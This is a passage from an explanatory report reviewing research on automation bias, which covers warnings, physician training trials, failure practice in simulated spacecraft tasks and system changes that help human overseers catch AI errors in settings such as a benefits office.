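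Vicente and Matute found a much weaker result when they used a general warning about errors and bias instead of a percentage. In their third experiment, warned students made errors on 32% of the samples where the AI was wrong, and unwarned students on 35%. The warning seems to have helped more after the researchers switched the AI off. Students who had worked with it then tended to repeat its mistake, but the warned group made errors 15% of the time and the unwarned group 24%. Students who had the AI's help still made more errors than students who had worked without it throughout.

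The first experiment also suggests that people can know a system's error rate and still follow its wrong advice. At the end, Vicente and Matute asked the students how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed students gave the most accurate average estimate, 22% compared with a true rate of about 17%, but they had followed the most wrong advice.

The effort of checking may explain part of the difference between these studies. Students in the tissue task had already practised classifying samples and could check a recommendation by looking at the picture, whereas students checking ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle had to solve the puzzle themselves. A warning can prompt someone to take a second look, but it is less likely to make them do several minutes of extra work. None of these experiments tested this explanation by varying the effort of checking, but it fits Beck and colleagues' finding that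 people corrected fewer errors when a correction took more work.

Other short texts have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and another in which a warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also cite a study in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely as those who were extremely familiar to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, so this finding is weak evidence of what a course would do for the unfamiliar clinicians.

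### A 20-hour course for physicians

The longest course in these studies was a 20-hour programme for physicians in Pakistan, which is more clearly training than a few minutes of reading. It covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed the course. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

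Three physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. Participating physicians who saw the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for the final choice of diagnosis alone.

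The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors, so the effect on those three was probably larger. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which would also have reduced the measured effect.

The trial therefore shows that automation bias can survive 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the training reduced that bias, because every participant had taken the course and the researchers varied only the quality of the advice. Flawed recommendations lowered the trained physicians' scores by 14 points on average. The course halved the damage if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, had no effect if they would have lost 14, and made the damage worse if they would have lost only 7.

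The researchers registered the trial to measure automation bias, not to evaluate a course, so this is not a flaw in the trial. But in an argument about a corrective plan, a critic could easily misuse the finding as proof that training is useless. The finding does rule out the claim that overseers are safe because they have completed a course, even a fairly long one with lessons on evaluating output.

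The 14-point gap also combines the effect of being misled by wrong advice with the effect of missing out on good advice. The physicians with unmodified recommendations had good advice on all six cases, while the others had wrong advice on three. Because no group worked unaided, the trial cannot show how much each effect contributed.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, raise a different objection, which is that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note might do just as badly. To show that the bias was specific to automation, the researchers would have needed to give some physicians the same errors under a human name. The experiment Sánchez describes included this comparison and showed similar harm from both sources, which supports the objection.

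The patient is equally at risk either way, so the objection does not make the result less worrying. But it suggests that a course might help more by teaching physicians to write down their own diagnosis before reading anyone else's than by explaining how language models work. This trial did not test that.

Qazi's team had run a related trial a few months earlier, which people could misread in the opposite direction. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that recruited 60 physicians, all with training on AI, of whom 58 finished. Those who could consult a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The researchers concluded that the result underscores a "critical need for AI education". LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, also describes training in evaluating AI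 output as essential.

The trial does not support that conclusion, because it too had no untrained group. It shows that access to the model helped trained physicians a great deal, but untrained physicians might have gained as much, or less. The model working alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the course had not taught them to make full use of the model's advice. LUMS reports that physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. An ideal course would help physicians recognise those cases and defer to the model more often in the rest.

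The Pakistani trial had no untrained group, and comparing it with a trial by Goh and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of its course. Sánchez describes Goh's trial, in which access to GPT-4 hardly helped 50 physicians, who scored a median of 76% with it and 74% without. The gain in the Pakistani trial was much larger, but physicians without AI there scored only about 43%, which left far more room to improve. The two trials also used different models.

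A later trial shows that people who have already had training can still improve when they see cues about the AI's reliability. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and again planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, beside each recommendation, a red, amber or green rating supplied by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

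The cues are a targeted alert, so they would count as an intermediate action on the action hierarchy. They may work less well outside the trial because the researchers inserted the errors by hand, and other language models can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would all make. A green light on a shared mistake could make a physician trust it more. The trial did not compare the cues with further training, so it does not show which works better.

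### A workshop that changed how students worked

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for a course. They gave a two-hour workshop to students aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Two days later, these students and others who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts were good, but the students did not know that the other half left out information the chatbot needed and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

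Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on how good the prompt had been. They scored slightly higher on the problems, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

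The difference in follow-up questions is large, and asking them is a behavior rather than a self-reported attitude. But Clerc and colleagues could not randomize students and instead assigned whole classes by timetable, so one group may have had better science students or a better teacher. Their analysis accounted for similarity among each student's six answers, but apparently not among students in the same class, so the results may be less certain than they look.

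Many students also dropped out. Of the 162 who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems, which left 76 workshop students and 40 controls to compare. Control students had only one session to attend, so only the workshop group could lose students between sessions. If the less motivated students stayed away at the end of the school year, the remaining workshop students would have looked better even if the workshop had taught them nothing.

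It is also unclear whether the workshop made students better at telling good prompts from poor ones. They accepted somewhat fewer good prompts as well, 74.4% compared with 79.2% for control students, though that difference could easily be chance. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was 0.53 compared with 0.28, but this difference was not statistically significant either. However, replacing a good prompt hurt the control students' answers but not the workshop students'. The workshop may have taught them to rewrite a prompt without losing what mattered in it, which would make unnecessary suspicion less harmful.

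None of this directly measures over-reliance on wrong output. Prompt quality reflects what the student sends to the chatbot, not whether the student notices errors in its answers. Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, to protect the students' privacy, so they could not check whether a student had accepted a particular false answer. A caseworker reviewing a finished letter usually has no prompt to improve, but asking follow-up questions is closer to an overseer's work, since a caseworker who doubts a letter can look for more evidence before approving it.

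The two-day delay is longer than in the experiments with texts and warnings, where the test followed immediately. It is still very short for testing a fix, because overseers need to remain careful for months, through long runs of correct output. Clerc and colleagues call for studies of how long the effect lasts.

### Knowledge and intentions

Many organisations judge a course by a quiz or survey at the end. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reported impressive results on measures of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 619 Australian adults without a university education to watch an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds about which health questions are risky to ask ChatGPT, view a set of images with the same content, or read an unrelated guide to healthy eating. They analysed data from 592 participants after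 excluding 27 whose responses failed fraud checks.

Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. For risky questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. For safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, the averages were all between 3.89 and 3.94. People who had seen the animation or images also knew more about ChatGPT and trusted it less.

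This is the selective effect that a good course should have, and the study was much larger than most of the others. But the researchers measured only what people intended to ask, immediately after telling them which questions to avoid. They did not show anyone a wrong answer, so the study did not test whether people would have caught one. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their changed intentions. Overseers also have less choice than these participants, because they receive the AI's output whether or not the system is suited to the case.

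Clerc and colleagues' data are a reason to be wary of such measures. The students filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and how they monitor their own thinking. Neither score predicted how they dealt with the chatbot or how well they did on the problems, and the correlations with their final marks were 0.01 and 0.04. The questionnaires may have been poor, since nobody had validated the AI questionnaire for this age group. Still, if a benefits office reported only that its caseworkers felt more confident or passed a quiz after a course, it would not have shown that they catch more wrong letters.

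### The studies side by side

In the table, figures for the trained or warned group come first.

| Study | Design | Length of training | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 school students, randomised, with an untrained group | About 4 minutes | Use of right and wrong ChatGPT answers | Wrong answers accepted: 48.7% v 55.9%, not significant; correct answers ignored: 36.8% v 19.1% |
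| Peters and Scharlau | 131 adults, randomised; both groups knew the AI could err | One instruction | Use of right and wrong advice | Wrong advice accepted: 44.2% v 46.0%; slightly less benefit from correct advice |
| Vicente and Matute | University students, randomised, with an unwarned group | A short message | Errors when the AI was wrong | Specific error rate: 13% v 29%; general warning: 32% v 35% in the third experiment |
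| Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice | 44 physicians, randomised to flawed or unmodified advice; all trained | 20 hours | Diagnostic score | 14 points lower with flawed advice; effect of training unknown |
| Qazi and colleagues, access to AI | 60 physicians, randomised to AI or no AI; all trained | 20 hours | Diagnostic score | 27.5 points higher with AI, after adjustment; effect of training unknown |
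| Clerc and colleagues | 116 school students, assigned by class, with an untrained group | 2 hours | Handling of poor prompts | Poor prompts accepted: 51.5% v 66.7%; follow-up questions: 59.2% v 27.9% |
| Ayre and colleagues | 592 adults, randomised, with an untrained group | Under 4 minutes | Intention to ask risky questions | 2.42 (animation) or 2.69 (images) v 3.12 out of 5; behaviour not measured |

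The studies that compared how trained and untrained people handled both correct and incorrect AI output all used very short training, and the study of a long course had no untrained group. So there is fairly good evidence against relying on a brief text, a reminder or a general warning, although telling people a specific error rate may help when checking is easy. Whether a serious course reduces over-reliance is still unknown. None of these studies compared trained and untrained professionals on a system they oversee at work.

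The conditions of the experiments probably favoured training. The AI was wrong in a sixth to half of cases, so participants saw errors soon after learning about them and had frequent reminders to stay alert. In the benefits office, the first wrong letter might not arrive until days after the course. But most participants were students or volunteers with little at stake. Professionals who answer for their decisions might take a course more seriously.

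A corrective plan should therefore include more than a course on the general limits of AI. The case is stronger for briefing overseers on a specific fact they lack, such as the late wage records. Unlike the texts and warnings, Clerc and colleagues' workshop also had students predict whether a prompt would work, try it, judge the answer and revise the prompt. That practice may have mattered more than the explanation of how language models work, but the researchers tested the two only together.

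## Whether practice with failures works better than instruction

Most courses and warnings tell people that AI makes mistakes. Trainees could instead encounter the system's mistakes before they start to oversee it. A caseworker who has approved a letter with errors in training and then learned what they missed may check later letters more closely than one who has only been told that such errors occur.

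Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this idea in experiments published between 2006 and 2012. The automation they used was much simpler than a modern AI model, but they recorded what people actually checked, which few studies of AI literacy have done.

### The simulated spacecraft

Participants looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which normally kept cabin oxygen, pressure and temperature within safe limits by itself. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor failed. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Some versions also carried out the repair once the participant agreed.

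Participants could check the aid against the spacecraft's instruments, but this took effort. They had to click on a tank level, flow rate or graph of recent readings to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to confirm. Meanwhile, participants had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random, so the task had the competing demands that encourage complacency.

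The researchers used the clicks to measure complacency directly. They worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, then calculated the share of those readings each participant opened. This let them identify someone who checked too little even if the aid had not yet made a mistake.

The aid could fail either by not reporting a fault, which tested for omission errors, or by reporting the wrong fault, which tested for commission errors.

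Many people who were only warned that an automated aid could be wrong still followed its wrong advice, which is called a commission error. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) told 42 engineering students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of another 14 students who faced the same fault without an aid, only one misdiagnosed it.

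### Practice with one kind of failure

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared this sort of warning with practice. All 24 participants knew that the aid could fail, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. About five of the 24 participants (21%) still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, mostly people who had been checking too little. These commission errors were too few for a reliable comparison between the two kinds of training.

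A 2006 conference paper by the same three researchers, probably on the same experiment, reported that practice with wrong diagnoses did not make participants look at the instruments more often while the alarm was silent. They had become warier of the aid's diagnoses but not of its alarm.

In the group's later study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail. They later excluded one student for not following the instructions. During an hour of training, the spacecraft developed ten faults. The aid reported all ten to half of the students and missed two for the rest. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

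The test lasted 100 minutes and included two faults that the aid missed and, at the very end, one that it misdiagnosed.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
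| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed fault, although the percentages come from small groups. About eight of ten students made the error without practice, compared with about two of eleven with it. At the second missed fault the groups did almost equally well, apparently because the students without practice had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore mainly helped people avoid one failure, which is still valuable if that failure is a missed cancer. Overseers at work may also learn more slowly from their mistakes. An overlooked fault soon pushed the spacecraft's readings out of range, but a caseworker who approves a wrong letter may never hear about it.

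The same practice had no visible effect on commission errors. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of practice, because the aid had already missed two faults for every student before it gave its wrong diagnosis. But the researchers also found no difference in how well students checked diagnoses over the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test. With 23 students, the study could have missed a modest difference.

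Together, the experiments suggest that practice helps mainly with the kind of failure people have practised. Another team trained 45 people on a simulated industrial process, tested them a week later, and found something similar. People who had practised with an aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed one.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include the possible failures of every automated function. The British mammography readers missed unmarked cancers but coped with false prompts, so their training would need to include scans where the software had marked nothing. Practice with false prompts alone probably wouldn't reduce the number of cancers they missed.

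These results seem to conflict with the 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the experiments, so he knew of the earlier results. The findings are compatible if "prevent" means eliminate, because some students still missed faults after practising. The review's other conclusion, that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency, also fits, because practising only with a reliable aid gave students no reason to doubt the alarm.

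### The effect of a single early failure

The largest Berlin experiment tested whether one failure is enough. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it, and the 2012 paper includes it as its second experiment. All 88 engineering students received a warning and practised with a reliable aid. For half of them, the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. Every student later faced a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones.

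Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, and the counts are compatible with a true reduction of about 3 to 29 percentage points. The early failure happened on the job rather than in training, but like a training case, it came before the wrong diagnosis.

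The researchers also stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

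This finding affects how a trainer should judge practice. Software can record that a caseworker opened the wage record before approving a letter, but not whether the caseworker read and understood it. Training that rewards caseworkers for opening the right records could teach them to click through the files and still approve wrong letters.

The size of the Berlin effects is not a reliable forecast for a corrective plan. Among students who had never seen a wrong diagnosis, the share who followed one ranged from 20% to 43% across the two 2012 experiments, although the task was nearly the same. The participants were mostly engineering students in their twenties, working with automation that had a handful of known faults. They had also spent hours learning to find those faults without the aid. Practice may make an overseer who cannot do the task alone more suspicious but no better at finding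 errors.

### Practice with the errors of current AI

Few researchers have trained people on the real errors of current AI systems and then measured whether those people catch more errors. In the closest recent study, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people descriptions of the kinds of question that a language model tends to get wrong. This training was closer to very specific instruction than to practice.

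Mozannar and colleagues (2023) had taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and found that this did not make them more accurate at answering exam questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that this was the wrong test, because someone may recognise that the model is unreliable on a question but be unable to answer it themselves. So they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, to predict when the model would fail, both before and after the teaching.

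Eighteen of the 20 participants improved after training. But there was no untrained group, and participants saw the same questions both times, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about them again. Accuracy also fell sharply on some subjects. It dropped from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied a pattern to questions it did not fit, while it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. Each subject had only a question or two on average, so the figures for individual subjects are unreliable, but there is a real risk that people will misapply what they learn.

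Recognising a likely error is more useful to a caseworker than to someone sitting an exam, because the caseworker can delay sending the letter and ask for help. This benefit depends on the caseworker having someone to ask and time to wait for an answer.

Watching an AI fail can also change how much people want to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw a generative AI tool produce diagrams with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of them. People who saw more errors were willing to pay less for the tool. This shows that they valued it less, but it doesn't show that they would have spotted a wrong diagram.

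The case for failure practice with current AI therefore rests mainly on analogy with the Berlin experiments. The analogy is reasonable for attention, since people become less attentive to any system that is nearly always right, but it is weaker for the errors themselves. A few readings could show whether the spacecraft's aid was right, whereas a language model can go wrong in many more ways, and a caseworker may have no single record that shows whether it did.

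### How long the benefit lasts

In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, trust in the aid fell sharply among those who saw it fail early, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students kept checking even as their trust returned. Over two hours they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no early failure.

This is encouraging, but two hours is a short time. A caseworker who sees 40 letters a day would get through 20 correct ones in half a day, and might then see nearly 200 more before the next error. The effect may have begun to fade even within the experiment. Among students who had seen an early failure, none of 22 followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 2 of 22 did after 20, though that difference could easily be chance. In the experiment with a one-week gap, the differences in trust that training had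 created disappeared during the test session. None of these experiments followed people for months.

Reichenbach and colleagues describe a process that would make the benefit fade. Each correct output raises trust, so people put less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens, the saved effort feels like a reward and they check even less. A failure reverses this, but only if people find out about it. In many offices they rarely do, so nearly all the pressure is toward less checking.

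A model update could make the training out of date. None of these studies tested an update, but in two of them, people who had practised with missed faults later encountered a wrong diagnosis, and the practice did not seem to protect them. Training on a model's old errors may therefore do little against new ones. It might even do harm if overseers keep watching for the old error and trust everything else.

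Failure patterns differ between models. Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of school mathematics problems that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five such groups for GPT-3.5-turbo, which together contained 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the newer GPT-4o, which contained 11.2% of its errors. People would have fewer patterns to learn for GPT-4o, but learning its one pattern would help them anticipate a much smaller share of its errors.

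### Designing the practice

Organisations sometimes have to rely on training, for instance while they wait for a change to the system. The steps below follow from the experiments, though nobody has tested them as a complete programme. Trainers should first confirm that overseers can do the task without the AI. In the 88-student experiment, students had to pass a test without the aid before they could work with it.

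1. List the failure types. The list should come from the system's own errors, including both wrong outputs and things it failed to raise. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (a paper on AI in breast imaging) similarly recommends basing prevention on the commonest errors in clinical practice.

Two measures from Stringham and colleagues help decide which patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all errors that fit the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit it divided by the number of correct ones. Suppose the benefits office finds 50 wrong letters in 10,000. Thirty of them involve late wage records, as do 60 correct letters. Coverage is 60% and the error ratio is 0.5, so one in three letters involving late records is wrong, and the pattern is well worth teaching. "Letters that mention wages" might cover 45 of the 50 errors,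 but if 4,500 correct letters also mention wages, the error ratio is only 0.01. Software may also be able to use a pattern as clear as the late records to hold letters back, which would be a stronger fix than teaching the pattern.

2. Build practice cases for each type. The benefits office would need letters that demand money from people who owe nothing, and also case files where the AI system should have raised a problem but did not. Real past errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Each type needs several cases that look different, so that caseworkers learn the error and not one memorable letter.

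3. Include correct outputs. Without them, caseworkers could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Some should resemble the errors closely, such as a letter about late wages where the sum is nevertheless right, because people can misapply a pattern they have just learned. In the missed-fault experiment the aid failed on two of the ten training faults. A similar share would give trainees enough errors to learn from in an hour, and later sessions could make errors rarer so that practice feels more like the job.

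4. Give feedback on the decision. Caseworkers should find out soon after each set of letters which errors they missed and which correct letters they rejected. The trainer can also ask what a record showed, since someone may have opened it without taking it in. This is more informative than praise for following the procedure.

5. Repeat the practice. No experiment establishes the right interval. An office could start with a short session every month and adjust the interval according to how many errors caseworkers catch in their normal work, which it can measure with seeded errors. The sessions need protected time, because a caseworker who has to clear 40 letters as well will hurry through them. Refreshers and observation are also what raise simulation training from a weaker to an intermediate action.

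6. Revise the cases after each model change. Before caseworkers rely on the new version, the office should have people review a sample of its output without seeing the old error list, then remove cases the model no longer gets wrong and add its new errors. Suppliers sometimes change a model without much notice, so the contract should require them to announce updates. Until caseworkers have practised on the new errors, the office should treat them as untrained for those errors.

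## Choosing a fix that changes the system

Because even good practice may not protect against errors for long, a planner should look for a change to the system before settling on training. One way is to start at the top of the hierarchy of controls and work down, asking at each level what the organisation could do, who has the power to do it, what it would cost and how it could fail.

Safety engineers in other industries already work in roughly this order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the version in international standards, in which designers first make the product itself safe, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, also says developers should eliminate a hazard if they can and otherwise reduce its likelihood or severity. A corrective plan should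 then name a manager to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, because otherwise that decision falls to the overseer.

The table applies the questions to the benefits office.

| Fix | What the office could do | Who can do it | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the use | Have caseworkers write the letters | Head of the service | Staff time | People make errors too |
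| Narrowing the use | Keep cases with late wage records away from the AI | Service manager and IT department | More manual work | The hard cases are difficult to identify |
| A tool that is easier to check | Link each figure in a letter to its source | Supplier, or the office when it buys a new tool | Purchase and testing | Caseworkers do not open the links |
| Narrower permissions | Remove access to the mail server | IT department | Slower letters | Someone gets the settings wrong |
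| Blocking irreversible actions | Hold deductions until the time for appeals has passed | Payments team | Later recovery of real debts | Claimants do not appeal |
| Automatic checks | Compare the sum in each letter with the case record | IT department or supplier | False alarms | The check misses other types of error |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Ask caseworkers for the sum owed before showing the letter | Whoever controls the software | Time on every case | Caseworkers guess, or abandon a correct answer |

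If the investigator lacks the power to make a change, the plan should name the person who has it and record that person's answer.

### Ending or narrowing the use

Ending the use of the AI makes sense if people working alone would make fewer errors than currently get past the overseer, but in some tasks they would make more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system built at Google DeepMind to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The system judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while online workers who researched the sentences themselves averaged 75.1%. An organisation with similar results would roughly double its errors if it replaced the AI with one worker per sentence. The workers were not professional fact-checkers, who might have done better.

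The researchers then tried giving workers only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, measured by how much its answers agreed across 50 runs. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

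In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained almost nothing from the same approach. They gave questions on reading, facts, science and deceptive AI behaviour to online workers and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Sending some uncertain questions to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify these. On deceptive behaviour, its confidence was about as good as chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that uncertainty is harder to calculate reliably for language models than for earlier predictive systems.

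An office should therefore look for a sign of difficulty that does not depend on the model's confidence, such as late wage records. It should test that sign on past letters before withholding any cases.

When an AI handles only some cases, overseers may treat its advice on those cases differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all or some of them. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the selective AI, while others tended to accept less. Greater acceptance was harmless in this experiment because all the advice was sound. In the benefits office, caseworkers who hear that the AI now handles only easy cases might accept more of its remaining errors, although the experiment did not test this.

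### Tools that are easier to check

A replacement tool can be safer without being more accurate if overseers can find its errors more easily. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) examines when an AI's explanations help people reject its mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reports that the 2023 paper's five studies had 731 participants, and that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

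A paragraph explaining why a claimant owes money may take as long to verify as the original calculation, while a link from each figure to the relevant wage record takes seconds to open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which listing sources in a language model's answers reduced people's over-reliance on it. But the answers did not explain how the sources supported them, so readers still had to work that out.

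Overseers may lose some of the benefit of buying a more accurate tool by overruling it when it is right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect deception were right 57% of the time with help from a weak model and 76% with help from a strong one. The strong model alone was right about 90% of the time, so people made its results worse by overruling it. People are generally poor at detecting deception, so the loss may be smaller in work they know well.

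Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking a tool will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so the first needed about a third more.

### Permissions, blocks and automatic checks

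These engineering controls, like Anthropic's suspension of internet access, do not rely on anyone noticing an error. However, there is little direct evidence on how they compare with training for human overseers.

The office can list the permissions the AI needs for its task and remove the rest. A system that drafts letters has to read case records, but not change them or send mail. Because the settings can be wrong, as Amazon's misconfigured role was, someone should try the forbidden actions from the AI's account after each change to the settings and confirm that they fail.

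When the AI needs a permission to be useful, the office can make its actions reversible. If the payment software holds each deduction until the appeal period ends, a wrong letter will still alarm the claimant, but the office can cancel the deduction before any money moves. The delay also gives the claimant, who may know that the wage figure is wrong, time to object. It protects people less if they are ill or do not understand the letter, so the office should not treat silence as agreement.

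An automatic check works best when it can compare the AI's output against a reliable record. Matching citations to a legal database, for example, would have caught the invented cases that the New York lawyers cited. But it would not catch a real case that does not support the lawyers' argument, and lawyers might scrutinise such a citation less once it had passed the check.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows why this limit matters by simulating the review of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Its main assumptions are that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors would be fixed. The researchers then varied how well the AI detects errors and counted the jurisdictions that would reach a target.

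| Share of detectable errors flagged | Reviewing only flagged cases | Adding ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 jurisdictions | 25 jurisdictions |
| 100% | 21 jurisdictions | 27 jurisdictions |

Even perfect flagging alone did worse than mediocre flagging combined with ordinary review, because the AI could not detect some types of error at all. These results follow from the researchers' assumptions, not from measurements, but they are still a good reason for the benefits office to keep reviewing some of the letters that pass its automatic check.

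The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering safeguards, since several imperfect ones can protect much better than one. The layers should fail for different reasons. Two checks that both use last month's wage records will miss the same errors, but a hold on deductions can still help when the records are wrong.

### Interfaces that make people decide first

When an office must keep the AI and have a person judge its output, it can still change how the output is presented to that person. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a design that interrupts a quick decision and pushes people to think. Such a design is best graded as intermediate on the action hierarchy, because software can require caseworkers to enter an answer before they see the AI's but cannot make them think their answer through.

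Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions about three-quarters of the time. Some saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to request the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

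In *To Trust or to Think*, when the AI suggested a wrong ingredient, participants chose it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately, compared with 48% with a forcing design. Forcing raised correct choices on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI got 49% right, so the designs undid less than half of the harm. Accuracy across all questions was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which suggests that participants also rejected some good advice.

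The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more on the full task, which also required finding a good replacement. An office that tests a forcing design only on caseworkers who enjoy mental effort may therefore overestimate its benefit.

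Forcing designs do not always help. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

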